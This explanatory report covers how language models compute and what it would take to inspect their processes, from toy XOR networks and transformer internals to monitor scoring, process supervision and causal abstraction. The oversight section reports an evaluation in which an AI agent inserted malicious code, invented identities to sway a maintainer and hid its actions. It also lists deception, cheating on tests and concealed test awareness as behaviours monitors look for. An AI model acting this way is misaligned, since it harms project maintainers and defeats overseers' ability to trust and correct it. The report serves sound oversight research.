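# What Counts as an Inspectable Process Inside a Neural Network

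## What happens inside a language model when it answers

A neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through a long series of multiplications and additions. Programmers specify the form of these calculations, and training sets the numbers they use by automatically adjusting them on examples. A large language model is a neural network that works on text, and chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT run on one. Anyone with a copy of the model can record every number it computes while answering. But the numbers are unlabeled, and a complete record does not by itself show whether the model worked out the answer, recalled it from its training text, or gave an answer that conflicts with information it had. People who want to oversee these systems have to decide which part of the computation to examine and how to interpret it.

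Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. In practice the unit is the token, which is a word or a piece of a word (in one of their examples, twelve German words become 27 tokens). Suppose the text is "So long and thanks for" and the vocabulary has only four words. The network gives each word a score: 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". The softmax function raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, giving probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Software outside the network then draws one word at random according to those probabilities. This step, called sampling, is why the same model can give two different answers to the same question. A setting called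 temperature, which divides the scores before the softmax, controls how strongly the draw favors high-scoring words. At a temperature of 0.5 the chance of "all" rises to 0.59, and at 0.1 it rises to 0.95.

### Parameters and activations

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training sets. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them. In the first and longest stage of training, the network predicts the next token in an enormous body of text, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. Later stages use example answers to instructions, then pairs of answers ranked by people or other models, then problems in mathematics and similar fields where a program can check the result. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) stress in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a survey of research on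 reverse-engineering networks, that developers design this training but not the mechanism it produces. There is therefore no specification to compare the parameters with.

Activations are the numbers that the network computes from one particular input. A prompt changes the activations and leaves the parameters as they were. A very small network, a standard teaching example, makes the difference concrete. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each of which is 0 or 1:

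h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2·h2

ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. The network has only four possible inputs, so a table can show its output for every one.

| x1 | x2 | x1 + x2 | h1 | x1 + x2 − 1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
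| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1, a function called exclusive or. The parameters are the multipliers and constants in the three formulas: the four 1s that multiply the inputs in h1 and h2, the constants 0 and −1, and the 1 and −2 in the last line. They are the same in every row, while the activations h1 and h2 vary with the inputs. Without the ReLU, the formulas simplify to y = 2 − (x1 + x2), which gives 2, 1, 1, 0, and no choice of parameters would make a straight-line formula like this compute exclusive or.

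Each row is a full trace of one forward pass, a single run from input to output, because it holds every intermediate number. A person can describe the calculation by saying that h1 counts the ones, h2 comes on only when there are two, and the last line uses h2 to cancel the count. The reader supplies this description, which isn't in the table, and can easily check it against the three formulas. The table also shows that the network discards information, since the second and third rows have the same h1 and h2. Someone who could see only those two numbers would know that one input was on but not which one.

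### Layers, attention and the residual stream

Today's large language models are mostly transformers, a type of network introduced in 2017. A transformer first replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for the token. It then passes these lists through a stack of layers, which number from 12 to 96 or more according to *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025). Every layer has two main parts. One, the feedforward part, works on each token separately and has the same form as the toy network, but is wider. It multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants, applies a function such as ReLU, then multiplies and adds again. In the original transformer, it took in 512 numbers, computed 2,048 intermediate ones from them and returned 512.

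The other part, attention, moves information from one token to another. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", the word "it" means the chicken, but if the last word were "wide", it would mean the road. A model that processes text from left to right reaches "it" before the last word, so it helps to draw on both "chicken" and "road". An attention head (one of several units that work in parallel in a layer) multiplies the numbers for each token by three learned tables of weights to produce three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the key of that token and of every earlier one by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. A softmax turns the resulting scores into proportions that sum to 1. The head then adds up the values, weighted by those proportions, and passes on the result. If "chicken"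 and "road" each get 0.4, most of what arrives at "it" comes from those two words.

Each part adds its result to a running total for that token, called the residual stream, without overwriting what came before. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this stream as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. Later layers take their input from this total, so an early layer can add something that a much later layer uses. The paper also points out that one could rotate the whole space of the residual stream, adjust the weights to match, and get a model that behaves identically even though the individual numbers in the stream are all different. The 500th number in the stream therefore need not mean anything on its own, unlike h2 in the toy network.

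After the last layer, one more table of weights turns the last token's final total into scores, which the softmax converts into probabilities. This completes the forward pass, which produces one token. Even a model of moderate size requires a lot of arithmetic. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card* lists 36 layers and 116.8 billion parameters for gpt-oss-120b, released in 2025, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss* page gives the width of its residual stream as 2,880. The stream's values after all 36 layers total 103,680 numbers per token, or more than 100 million for a text of a thousand tokens, not counting anything computed inside the layers. Only about 5.1 billion of the parameters are used for any one token, because each layer holds 128 alternative feedforward networks and a small router selects among them based on what the model is processing.

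### How the output becomes input

A 300-token answer takes 300 forward passes. The software appends each sampled token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, until the model produces a special token that marks the end. The parameters stay fixed throughout.

Through this loop, written reasoning, or chain of thought, contributes to the model's computation. One of Jurafsky and Martin's examples asks how much seed Herman needs if he feeds the birds half a cup each morning and half a cup each afternoon from December to February. The worked solution first adds 31, 31 and 28 to get 90 days, then adds the two half cups, then multiplies. Once "90" is in the text, every later pass receives it as input and does not have to compute it again. Within a single pass, results move only upwards through the layers. Attention lets a later token draw on the intermediate numbers computed for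 earlier tokens, but a result from the top layer can return to the bottom only as a token that the model has written. Developers now train models to write out such steps by default, often at length, before they answer.

Agents, models that act by calling other programs, use the same loop. The model writes a command, such as a web search. Other software carries it out and adds the result to the text, which the next forward pass takes as input. In one example from the textbook, a model has to name a device, other than the Apple Remote, that can control the program the remote was originally made for. The model searches for the remote and finds that the program is an old media center called Front Row. It then searches for "Front Row", but the search fails and returns a list of similar titles. The model writes that it needs "Front Row (software)", searches for that, and finds the answer. A reader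 can follow each step because it is written in the text.

### What overseers look for, and when

In this report, an overseer is anyone who has to judge whether a model is safe to train further, release or keep in use, such as its developer, a government institute or a company that deploys it. Four kinds of behaviour recur in this work. A model may deceive, for instance by reporting that it did something it did not do. It may cheat on tests, for example by passing the automatic check on a programming task without solving the task. Training can reward this by accident because the training program uses only the result of the check. The model may also take actions that nobody authorised. Finally, it may recognise that it is being tested without mentioning this, which would make its good behaviour in the test weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

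*Rogue AI agents*, a post by an interpretability researcher, describes a case that combines two of them. In an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, a model acting as an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, invented identities to influence its maintainer, and then tried to hide its actions. The testers had given the model internet access and turned off some of the provider's safeguards. Standard security monitoring caught the attempt without anyone needing to look inside the model.

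*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a report from the same institute, separates auditing, monitoring and investigating, which correspond roughly to the periods before release, during use and after an incident. An auditor has time to run the model repeatedly on the same input, but must guess what inputs it will later receive. Monitoring deals with the real inputs, but must use little enough compute to run on all of them. An investigator knows which episode matters, but depends on the records kept at the time.

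AI models do much of the monitoring. *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reports that companies, governments and outside organisations already use models as monitors in training, evaluation and deployment. A black-box monitor has access only to what the watched model writes and does, which may include its written reasoning. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, OpenAI researchers found that monitors with access to the reasoning considerably outperformed those with access only to the actions, though they still missed some misbehaviour. A white-box monitor also has access to activations or parameters, which requires access to the model itself. Anyone can get that access for an open-weight model such as gpt-oss, but outsiders need the developer's permission for a closed model.

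### Scoring a monitor

Most monitors, of either kind, give each run of a model a suspicion score, and an overseer needs to know how far to trust it. For example, a monitor might score nine runs that testers already know to be cheating or honest. The four cheating runs get 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the five honest runs get 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Pairing every cheating run with every honest one makes 20 pairs, and the cheating run has the higher score in 17 of them. The monitor's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is therefore 17/20, or 0.85. A monitor that guessed at random would get about 0.5, and a perfect one would get 1.

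AUROC measures how well the scores rank the runs, but acting on a score requires choosing a threshold. With an alarm at 0.5 and above, this monitor flags three of the four cheating runs, a detection rate of 75 per cent, and one of the five honest runs, a false-positive rate of 20 per cent.

How useful the monitor is depends on the base rate, the share of runs that involve cheating. If it watches 10,000 runs, 100 of which involve cheating, and both rates hold, it raises 75 correct alarms and 1,980 false ones (20 per cent of the 9,900 honest runs), so about one alarm in 27 is correct. In a test set with 100 cheating and 100 honest runs, the same monitor at the same threshold would raise 75 correct alarms and 20 false ones, so nearly four in five would be correct, even though its AUROC is the same in both settings.

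With a stricter alarm threshold of 0.75, the monitor flags none of the five honest runs but catches only two of the four cheating ones. Five honest runs are also too few to show that false alarms are rare. If the true false alarm rate at that threshold were as high as 40 per cent, there would still be about an 8 per cent chance of seeing no alarms in five honest runs. Published figures for monitors usually rest on far more than nine runs, but their usefulness still depends on how many honest runs the testers used and how common the behaviour will be where the monitor has to work.

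### Three candidates for "the process"

An overseer who asks to see the process behind an answer could mean the model's parameters, a forward pass, or the written reasoning. The parameters exist before the model processes any input and govern its response to every input, as the toy network's multipliers and constants govern all four rows of its table. A large model has billions of them, however, and none are labelled. A forward pass has a complete record, but the record covers one input and consists of numbers. Written reasoning is in ordinary language, and later passes take it as input, but it contains only what the model wrote down. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from several laboratories, warns that this source of evidence may be fragile. Whether any of the three gives an overseer something to inspect depends on whether it is available, readable,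 tied to what the model does, and covered well enough for the decision at hand.

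## Whether a trained network has a process that can be supervised

Stuhlmüller and Byun made a well-known argument in Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022) that training does not give a network the kind of process that people can supervise, however much of its computation they record. The post explains why Ought, a research organisation that built the AI research assistant Elicit, preferred to assemble such systems from steps that people understand.

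### Judging the steps or judging the result

Supervising outcomes means scoring a system's final result and adjusting whatever produced it, while supervising a process means checking whether each step is the right thing to do. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it. Archaeologists trust a date for the first stone tools because they can reason about the sediment layer where the tools lay, whose iron-bearing minerals reflect the earth's magnetic polarity at the time. Neither group relies on past results from very similar tasks.

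The next premise is that training adjusts a network's parameters based only on the final output. Nobody checks whether a particular multiplication in a particular layer makes sense. Each layer ends up with "the matrices that make the neural net as a whole work well" (matrices here are tables of weights). Stuhlmüller and Byun conclude that neural networks are always judged by outcomes "to some extent".

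Ought describes a spectrum between supervising outcomes and supervising process. At one end, a developer could train one network to go straight from question to answer. At the other, the developer could train separate networks to write search queries, pick out relevant extracts and summarise them, each on human demonstrations of that one step. Ought places WebGPT, a system from OpenAI, in between, because it learned whichever search strategies led to highly rated final answers. Even with separate networks, outcomes still shape the inside of each one, so the developer has only shortened the unsupervised stretches.

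Their example of a misleading label is MuZero, an agent that learned Go, chess and shogi to expert level without human data. It has three networks. The first turns an observation, such as a board position, into an internal state. The second takes a state and a move and produces the next state. The third estimates how good a state is and which moves to consider. Training adjusts all three together to earn reward and to be consistent with one another. This requires only that the three functions, chained together, lead to good moves, so the numbers in a state need not stand for pieces on squares. Calling the second network a "world model" because it seems to predict what will happen can therefore mislead.

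The toy network from the previous section shows how outcomes can leave the inner steps open. It computed exclusive or by counting the ones and cancelling the count when there were two. Here is a different network that does the same job:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)

y = h1 + h2

In this network, h1 turns on only when the first input alone is on, and h2 only when the second alone is on. Both networks output 0, 1, 1, 0 on the four rows of the table, so scoring only those outputs during training does not favor either network. But when both inputs are 0.5, the counting network outputs 1 and this one outputs 0.

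Ought worries that a capable system trained on outcomes will find ways to raise its score without doing what people wanted, for example by compromising the sensors that feed the measurement. For some tasks, such as forecasting decades ahead, the outcomes also arrive too late to score. Even if a system starts with meaningful parts, they can lose their meaning when a developer tunes them all together for one overall measure. Each part drifts towards whatever improves that measure, and soon nobody can interpret it on its own.

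### Objections to supervising steps

Readers who commented on Ought's post doubted that this preference would last, or that it should. One expected strong commercial pressure to tune everything end to end, but thought modular systems might win on cost, because one general vision network could serve many robots. Stuhlmüller and Byun themselves concede that in vision and language processing, end-to-end systems replaced structured ones and performed much better.

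Another reader questioned whether designed steps are easier for people to check. On this view, someone who knows what outcome a system was optimised for, and in what environment, can often predict its failures better than those of an equally capable program with thousands of handwritten lines. It may also be easier to search automatically for inputs that break the optimised system. This is a fair point about large programs, but the predictions are only as good as the match between the training environment and the place of use. For example, knowing that both toy networks learned exclusive or doesn't help someone predict their outputs for inputs of 0.5, which can be calculated directly from their formulas.

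Byrnes raises a different objection in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* (2023). Byrnes imagines an AI system that has to develop a cheaper lidar, a laser sensor for cars. The system thinks, prints its next step, carries it out, and repeats. People audit a random printout and use their verdict to train the system. Each printout results from thinking the auditors can't see, so Byrnes says that calling this process-based is "almost a shell game", even though the auditors seem to see exactly what the system is doing. The same objection applies to a language model's written reasoning, because each step comes from forward passes that nobody has judged step by step. Training pressure may also affect the text, but that is a separate problem.

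Byrnes later decided that the name covered two proposals. Ought's version seems to depend on limiting how much unseen computation happens between visible steps. In the version put forward by the writer Holden Karnofsky, a system could think unobserved for five hours and then propose an email, as long as it had no internet access or human contact in the meantime and training never rewarded it for what happened after the email went out. This version, now also called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), is meant to avoid rewarding a system for gaining power in the real world, which doesn't require anyone to see the computation. Limiting unseen computation would help inspection more directly, but Byrnes expects that a system allowed very little of it between steps, though less worrying, would probably be much less useful.

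### A forward pass is already a sequence of steps

The strong reply to Ought is that supervising steps is different from inspecting them. Supervising steps during training requires people to judge them and reward the right ones, while inspecting steps requires people to read them, however they came about. The steps of a forward pass are explicit, and a full trace records them all. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compare research on neural networks with the natural sciences. They say that researchers on neural networks can observe exactly, repeat an experiment perfectly and alter any part of the system at any moment. A biologist would need to know every reaction in every cell to be in a similar position. A person who looks at the formulas can tell the two exclusive-or networks apart, which was impossible from their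 outcomes.

Brains are a precedent for finding mechanisms in a system that did not evolve to be easy to understand. Millière and Buckner (2024), in the second part of *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, point out that nervous systems evolved over millions of years and are black boxes too, yet neuroscientists keep uncovering their mechanisms, from the release of chemicals between neurons up to learning and memory.

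Programs designed by people aren't always readable either. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel discusses climate models that scientists have built up over the years from many smaller models, held together with kludges, which are local fixes that make the program run but have no basis in the theory. A tidy description of the algorithm may therefore be wrong about what the program does. Creel also considers genetic programming, in which a computer produces new programs by recombining and mutating the most successful ones. People may know what class of algorithm the winner belongs to without knowing the algorithm itself. Selecting programs by their results therefore makes them harder to read, but doesn't determine whether anyone can read them.

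The part of Ought's argument that survives concerns the burden of proof. The builders of a machine made from understood parts can explain why each part is there, whereas someone has to find out what a trained network's parts do after it is trained, and may fail. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the assumption that this can succeed the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its weak form is that humans can understand most of what matters for the behaviour of such a system. They offer it as a conjecture, without arguments.

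Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that it would be close to a miracle if a network made accurate predictions about cases it wasn't trained on and nothing inside it corresponded to the structure of those cases. Philosophers have long used this form of argument to defend belief in electrons. But such structure can exist without anyone being able to understand it, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow that a network may also have memorised some answers or rely on faulty rules of thumb.

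### What a full trace proves

A full trace has another name in this literature. Given a network f and an input x that yields the output y, Ayonrinde and Jaburi define the "straightforward explanation" as the trace of f(x), and they observe that it is a formal proof that f(x) = y. For the counting network with both inputs on, the proof is short:

x1 + x2 = 2, so h1 = ReLU(2) = 2

x1 + x2 − 1 = 1, so h2 = ReLU(1) = 1

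y = 2 − 2·1 = 0

Every line of the trace is correct, but a person who had only these lines could not tell that the network computes XOR, or what it would do if only one input were on. Traces for all four rows of the truth table would establish which function it computes, but only because those rows cover every possible input.

A larger relative of the same network shows what an explanation adds. Suppose it has 20 inputs, each 0 or 1, and call their sum s:

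h1 = ReLU(s)

h2 = ReLU(s − 1)

h3 = ReLU(s − 2)

y = h1 − 2·h2 + h3

There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible inputs, and each has its own trace. A reader of the formulas needs only three cases. If s is 0, everything is 0. If s is 1, only h1 is on and y is 1. If s is 2 or more, y = s − 2(s − 1) + (s − 2), which is always 0. So the output is 1 when exactly one input is on. That sentence replaces more than a million traces, and the same argument works with 200 inputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect understanding with this kind of compression, in which a person can recover or predict many observations from something much shorter. They add that brevity alone is not enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original document but no easier to understand.

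In a large model, the gap between proof and explanation is very wide. gpt-oss-120b uses 5.1 billion parameters for each token, and each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication. A person doing one multiplication a second, nonstop, would need about 160 years to check the multiplications for a single token. A computer can repeat them almost instantly, but this only confirms that the same input gives the same output. No one can collect enough traces to cover all the possibilities, as four traces did for the toy network. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts.

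Scientists met this problem long before language models. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2008) quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a computer that could follow every molecule in a glass of water. The computer would produce "a mountain of computer tape", and Weinberg asked how anyone would recognise turbulence or temperature in it.

A short explanation can also predict a network's outputs but be wrong about how it computes them. "Count the ones, and cancel if there are two" predicts every output of the second exclusive-or network, but that network doesn't compute a count. When both inputs are on, the explanation implies a count of 2 somewhere inside the network, but the activations are both 0. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a match in outputs behavioural faithfulness. They reserve explanatory faithfulness for an explanation whose intermediate values match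 the network's, layer by layer.

### "Only" matrix multiplication

A network can have a process worth looking for even though its trace consists of multiplications, additions and a few other simple operations. Inferring otherwise from the simplicity of the operations is an example of what Millière and Buckner called the redescription fallacy in the first part of *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024). They were criticizing the claim that a language model cannot model some mental capacity because it merely performs linear algebra or predicts the next token. By the same reasoning, a piano could not produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers that strike strings, and a brain could not think because it is a collection of firing neurons. Such an argument needs a further premise, supported by evidence, that a system of this description cannot carry out the process in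 question. That premise is false for the toy network, which counts using additions, multiplications and ReLUs.

In the second part of the work, Millière and Buckner write that one could in principle describe a language model completely as one giant mathematical function, but that this description alone would be useless for explaining what the model does in a specific context. A full trace therefore cannot show that there is an intelligible process, and we cannot rule one out just because the trace is all arithmetic.

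This also limits what we can conclude from MuZero. Ought claims that MuZero's "world model" need not capture the dynamics of the game in a form that people can interpret. Showing that it does not would require examining the trained network. Millière and Buckner likewise argue that a language model's architecture, size, training data and training objective often leave such questions open, so researchers have to settle them with experiments on the trained model.

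### Opaque to whom

Someone can have a complete record of a process and still understand little of it. Humphreys, a philosopher of science, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", the parts that matter for knowing whether to accept the result. He calls it essentially opaque if the person's nature makes this knowledge impossible.

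Whether a forward pass is opaque in this sense depends on which elements count as relevant. If every multiplication is relevant, the 160 years make a large model's pass essentially opaque to any human. If the relevant elements are the steps of an algorithm, as in the three cases above, the pass may be opaque only until someone works out the algorithm. The definition doesn't specify which elements are relevant, and Greif notes in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that people's interests differ and that there is often no universal standard. For example, an engineer looking for a numerical error and an auditor looking for deception would need to know different things about the same pass.

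Parameters fit the definition less well, because Humphreys is concerned with processes. In his account, code in a file has a disposition to produce a simulation, but becomes one only when a machine runs it. The same applies to a file of parameters, in which nothing happens. The unknown for an overseer is how the network would respond to inputs that nobody has tried.

The definition is also all or nothing, since one unknown relevant element makes a process opaque. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, argues that opacity comes in degrees, a view that suits oversight better. A monitor that detects three in four cheating runs is useful to an overseer who knows very little else about the model.

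The knower may be another AI system, which might find regularities in a trace that no person could. The overseer would then rely on that system's report and need a way to check it. *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems* (Mann, Crook and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar difficulty among people, which it calls epistemic dependence, when an expert who lacks a colleague's training cannot assess the colleague's contribution.

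Greif also distinguishes not knowing how a model operates from not knowing what it represents. A person can follow every line of the toy network without knowing whether x1 and x2 are two votes or two sensors on a door, and so without knowing what an output of 1 means.

### Algorithm, code and run

Creel divides transparency into three forms. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a program carries out. Structural transparency is knowing how the code implements that algorithm. Run transparency is knowing what happened in a particular run of the program, including the hardware and data used.

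People can understand an algorithm, its code or a particular run without understanding the other two. Cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey implemented the same model in two standard software packages and compared the results. They found coding errors that the field had missed despite knowing the algorithm. On telescopes carried by balloons, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics, so someone who knew the algorithm and the code perfectly would still have to examine the particular run to find the corrupted data.

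Applied to neural networks, the three forms divide roughly as follows.

| Form of transparency | What the parameters offer | What a forward pass offers |
|---|---|---|
| Functional: the algorithm | They determine it for every input, but nobody has written it down | Evidence about the part of it that this input uses |
| Structural: its realisation | Which weights carry out which step, once someone knows the steps | Which activations hold the intermediate results for this input |
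| Run: one occasion | Nothing until the network runs | Every number computed from this input |

In Creel's terms, a full trace gives a great deal of run transparency but may give no functional transparency. Creel notes that people can always trace a program's path of execution, but that tracing one path does not make the whole program transparent. On that path, the program might stop immediately with an error message.

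The structural form fits neural networks least well. In ordinary software, a programmer chooses an algorithm and writes code for it, and a map of the components shows how they work together. A network's handwritten code will run any parameters of the right shape, good or bad, so it reveals little about what distinguishes one trained model from another. Creel accepts that a map of components is not enough when they are tiny, simple and very numerous. One could follow the response of every neuron in a small image classifier and still not know why the classifier succeeded or how much each neuron contributed.

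Functional transparency also needs care because there are two algorithms to know, and someone can know the one that trains the parameters without knowing the one that the trained parameters carry out.

One of Creel's examples shows that the boundary of a run is also uncertain. Google researchers took a network that recognised objects in photographs and generated images that it would classify as dumbbells. The images included arms, apparently because the training photographs often showed somebody lifting the weights. Creel counts this as a gain in run transparency because it revealed something about the training data. But the finding is about a tendency that training left in the parameters, so it applies to every photograph the network later classifies. The boundary is also unclear for a language model's answer, which takes many forward passes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish explanations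 of a model from explanations of the system that contains it. Traces of the passes would be an incomplete record of how the system reached its answer if they left out the tokens drawn between passes or any search results.

### Four tests for an inspectable process

These distinctions suggest four tests for anything someone proposes to inspect. The tests are this report's own summary, not a standard from the literature.

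The process has to be available, meaning that the overseer can obtain it or an adequate record of it. Mann and colleagues name eight sources of opacity, and two of them, intentional concealment (as with a closed model's parameters) and lost knowledge, can prevent this whatever the network is like inside. Activations are easier to recover than most lost records, because an overseer who has kept the parameters and the exact text, including the sampled tokens, can recompute them.

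The record must also be readable, meaning that the overseer can turn it into statements that a person can understand and check with the tools and time available. Complexity can prevent this, and so can what Mann and colleagues call foreign representation. A representation may be foreign only in format, as when a pattern of many numbers stands for "tree", or it may be foreign in content, as when the network responds to a pattern for which people have no concept. The toy network is already readable, but a large model's trace is not. Better tools could change that, so a failure to meet this requirement may be temporary.

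The overseer must read something causally tied to the behaviour. Creel describes a method called LIME, which explains a single decision by fitting a simple formula to a classifier's outputs for similar cases. For a medical system, it might report that sneezing and headache without fatigue led to a diagnosis of flu. A doctor may find this helpful, but the system weighs hundreds or thousands of small factors and never uses the simple formula. A raw trace does not have this problem, since its numbers are the computation, but a description of the trace can. The remedy is to test the description by intervening on the network. Millière and Buckner adopt an account of causation on which one thing directly causes another if changing the first, with everything else held fixed, would change the second. In the counting network with both inputs on, forcing h2 to 0 raises the output from 0 to 2, as expected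 if h2 cancels the count. Causal abstraction, the subject of the next section, extends this kind of check to a whole algorithm.

Finally, the inspection has to cover enough for the decision it supports. An overseer might understand one step of a computation but miss a more important one, or understand one answer and know nothing about the next. Ayonrinde and Jaburi expect guarantees about a critical system to require a more precise explanation than monitoring or steering would. To investigate a single answer, it may be enough to understand the passes that produced it. To approve a model for release, an overseer needs reason to be confident about inputs the model has not yet received. Even the counting network has to be inspected again if someone connects it to sensors that can report 0.5.

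## What shows that a forward pass carries out particular steps

A reader can see from the counting network's formulas that h2 cancels the count. Nobody can read a large model's parameters that way, so a claim about its steps starts as a guess, and researchers need an experiment that could prove it wrong.

The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels of describing an information-processing system: what it computes and why, the algorithm and representations it uses, and the physical parts that carry the algorithm out. The two exclusive-or networks in the previous section compute the same thing by different algorithms. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) argues that a system runs a particular algorithm only if changing a part of the system has the same effect as changing the corresponding step of the algorithm.

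### Swapping values between two runs

In the basic experiment, activation patching, a researcher copies some activations from one run of a network, the source, into another run of the same network, the base, and lets the base run continue. In the counting network, a base run on input (1, 0) has h1 = 1 and h2 = 0, and outputs 1. A source run on input (1, 1) has h2 = 1. Copying that value into the base run gives y = 1 − 2·1 = −1, a number the network never outputs without patching.

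This shows that h2 influences the output, but not what h2 stands for. To test a claim about that, the researcher makes the same swap in a proposed algorithm and compares the results. Setting a variable to the value it would have had on another input is an interchange intervention. Here the algorithm might be to count the ones and subtract 2 if both inputs are on:

N = x1 + x2

Q = 1 if both inputs are on, otherwise 0

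y = N − 2Q

The researcher also has to say where the network stores these variables, and the obvious guess is N = h1 and Q = h2. With Q taken from the source, the algorithm also gives 1 − 2·1 = −1, so the guess passes this trial.

An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if such trials always agree under a fixed mapping. Geiger and colleagues write the condition as

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

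L is the network, H is the algorithm, and i is an intervention on the network. The function ω translates that intervention into one on the algorithm, and τ translates the network's resulting state into values of the algorithm's variables. Intervening on the network and then translating its state must give the same values as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm with it.

Mappings for trained networks are rarely perfect, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of n trials in which the two outputs agree:

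IIA = (1/n) · Σₖ [ network(bₖ, Z ← Z(sₖ)) = algorithm(bₖ, V ← V(sₖ)) ]

In trial k, bₖ is the base input and sₖ is the source input. V is a variable of the algorithm, and Z is the part of the network that the mapping assigns to it. The square bracket is 1 if the outputs are equal and 0 if they aren't. For a language model, the output is usually the most likely next token. The toy network has four possible bases and four possible sources, which makes 16 trials for Q. The counting algorithm passes all of them, so its IIA is 1.

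These trials use only values that some input produces. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) proves that passing all of them is equivalent to satisfying the full relation restricted to those values. The trials don't show what the network would do if something set h2 to 5, a value that no input produces.

### Two algorithms that fit equally well

A different algorithm also passes every trial. It computes P, which is 1 if at least one input is on (OR), and Q, which is 1 if both are on (AND), then subtracts Q from P. The mapping is P = h1 − h2 and Q = h2. The table shows both algorithms under the same swap, with (1, 0) as the base and (1, 1) as the source.

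| | Count, subtract 2 if both | OR minus AND |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping | N = h1, Q = h2 | P = h1 − h2, Q = h2 |
| Formula | y = N − 2Q | y = P − Q |
| Variables in the base run | N = 1, Q = 0 | P = 1, Q = 0 |
| Variables after taking Q from the source | N = 1, Q = 1 | P = 1, Q = 1 |
| Algorithm's output | −1 | 0 |
| Neurons after the swap | h1 = 1, h2 = 1 | h1 = 2, h2 = 1 |
| Network's output | −1 | 0 |

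The two algorithms give different results when Q is swapped, but the network's output matches both because each mapping turns "swap Q" into a different operation on the neurons. Under the counting algorithm, only h2 changes. Under OR minus AND, the researcher has to hold h1 − h2 at 1 while raising h2 to 1, so h1 rises to 2. No other swap distinguishes the algorithms either, because substituting h1 = P + Q and h2 = Q into the network's formula gives P − Q for any values of P and Q. The interventions therefore can't show which of the two algorithms the network "really" runs.

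Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, prove that all of a network's abstractions survive a new description of its variables if that description recodes each block of variables separately and, at most, reorders the blocks. A description that mixes blocks breaks at least one abstraction, though others may survive. Replacing N and Q with P and Q mixes blocks, since P = N − Q. Setting Q to 1 then no longer sets the neurons to fixed values, because h1 becomes 1 if the base input was (0, 0) and 2 if it was (1, 0).

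Requiring each variable to have its own neuron would settle the matter here. Under that rule, the best mapping for OR minus AND reads P from h1 (0 for 0, and 1 for 1 or 2) and Q from h2. It passes only 10 of the 16 trials, an IIA of 0.625, while the counting algorithm still passes all 16. But trained networks seldom keep one concept per neuron. Geiger and colleagues describe a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects are alike in the same way. Researchers found no algorithm by grouping its neurons, but found the expected one after rotating the space of a layer's activations. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that the individual numbers in a transformer's residual stream need not mean anything. Researchers therefore have to allow some freedom in the mapping, and *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that several mappings can work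 even for one network and one algorithm.

### A mapping that can fit anything

Researchers usually look for a mapping with distributed alignment search, which trains one by gradient descent until swaps in the network produce the outputs that the algorithm requires. The original version allows only rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the mapping can be any reversible function of a layer's activations, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network, given five assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. Different inputs must produce different activations in every layer. For every layer and every possible output, some setting of that layer's activations must lead to that output. The network must already solve the task, and it must be large enough to fit the algorithm with at least one neuron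 to spare in each layer.

The proof builds the mapping by giving every activation pattern that an input can produce a unique code number and writing that code into each of the new variables. Suppose the base input has code 12 and the source has code 7. Before a swap, every variable holds 12. Afterward, one variable holds 7 and the others still hold 12. No input produces this combination, so the mapping can be defined to translate it back into any unused activation pattern from which the remaining layers produce the algorithm's answer for this swap. There are always enough unused patterns, because activations can take uncountably many values and there are only countably many inputs. The mapping therefore contains the algorithm's answer to every possible swap, while the network contributes a record of its input and the ability to produce each output.

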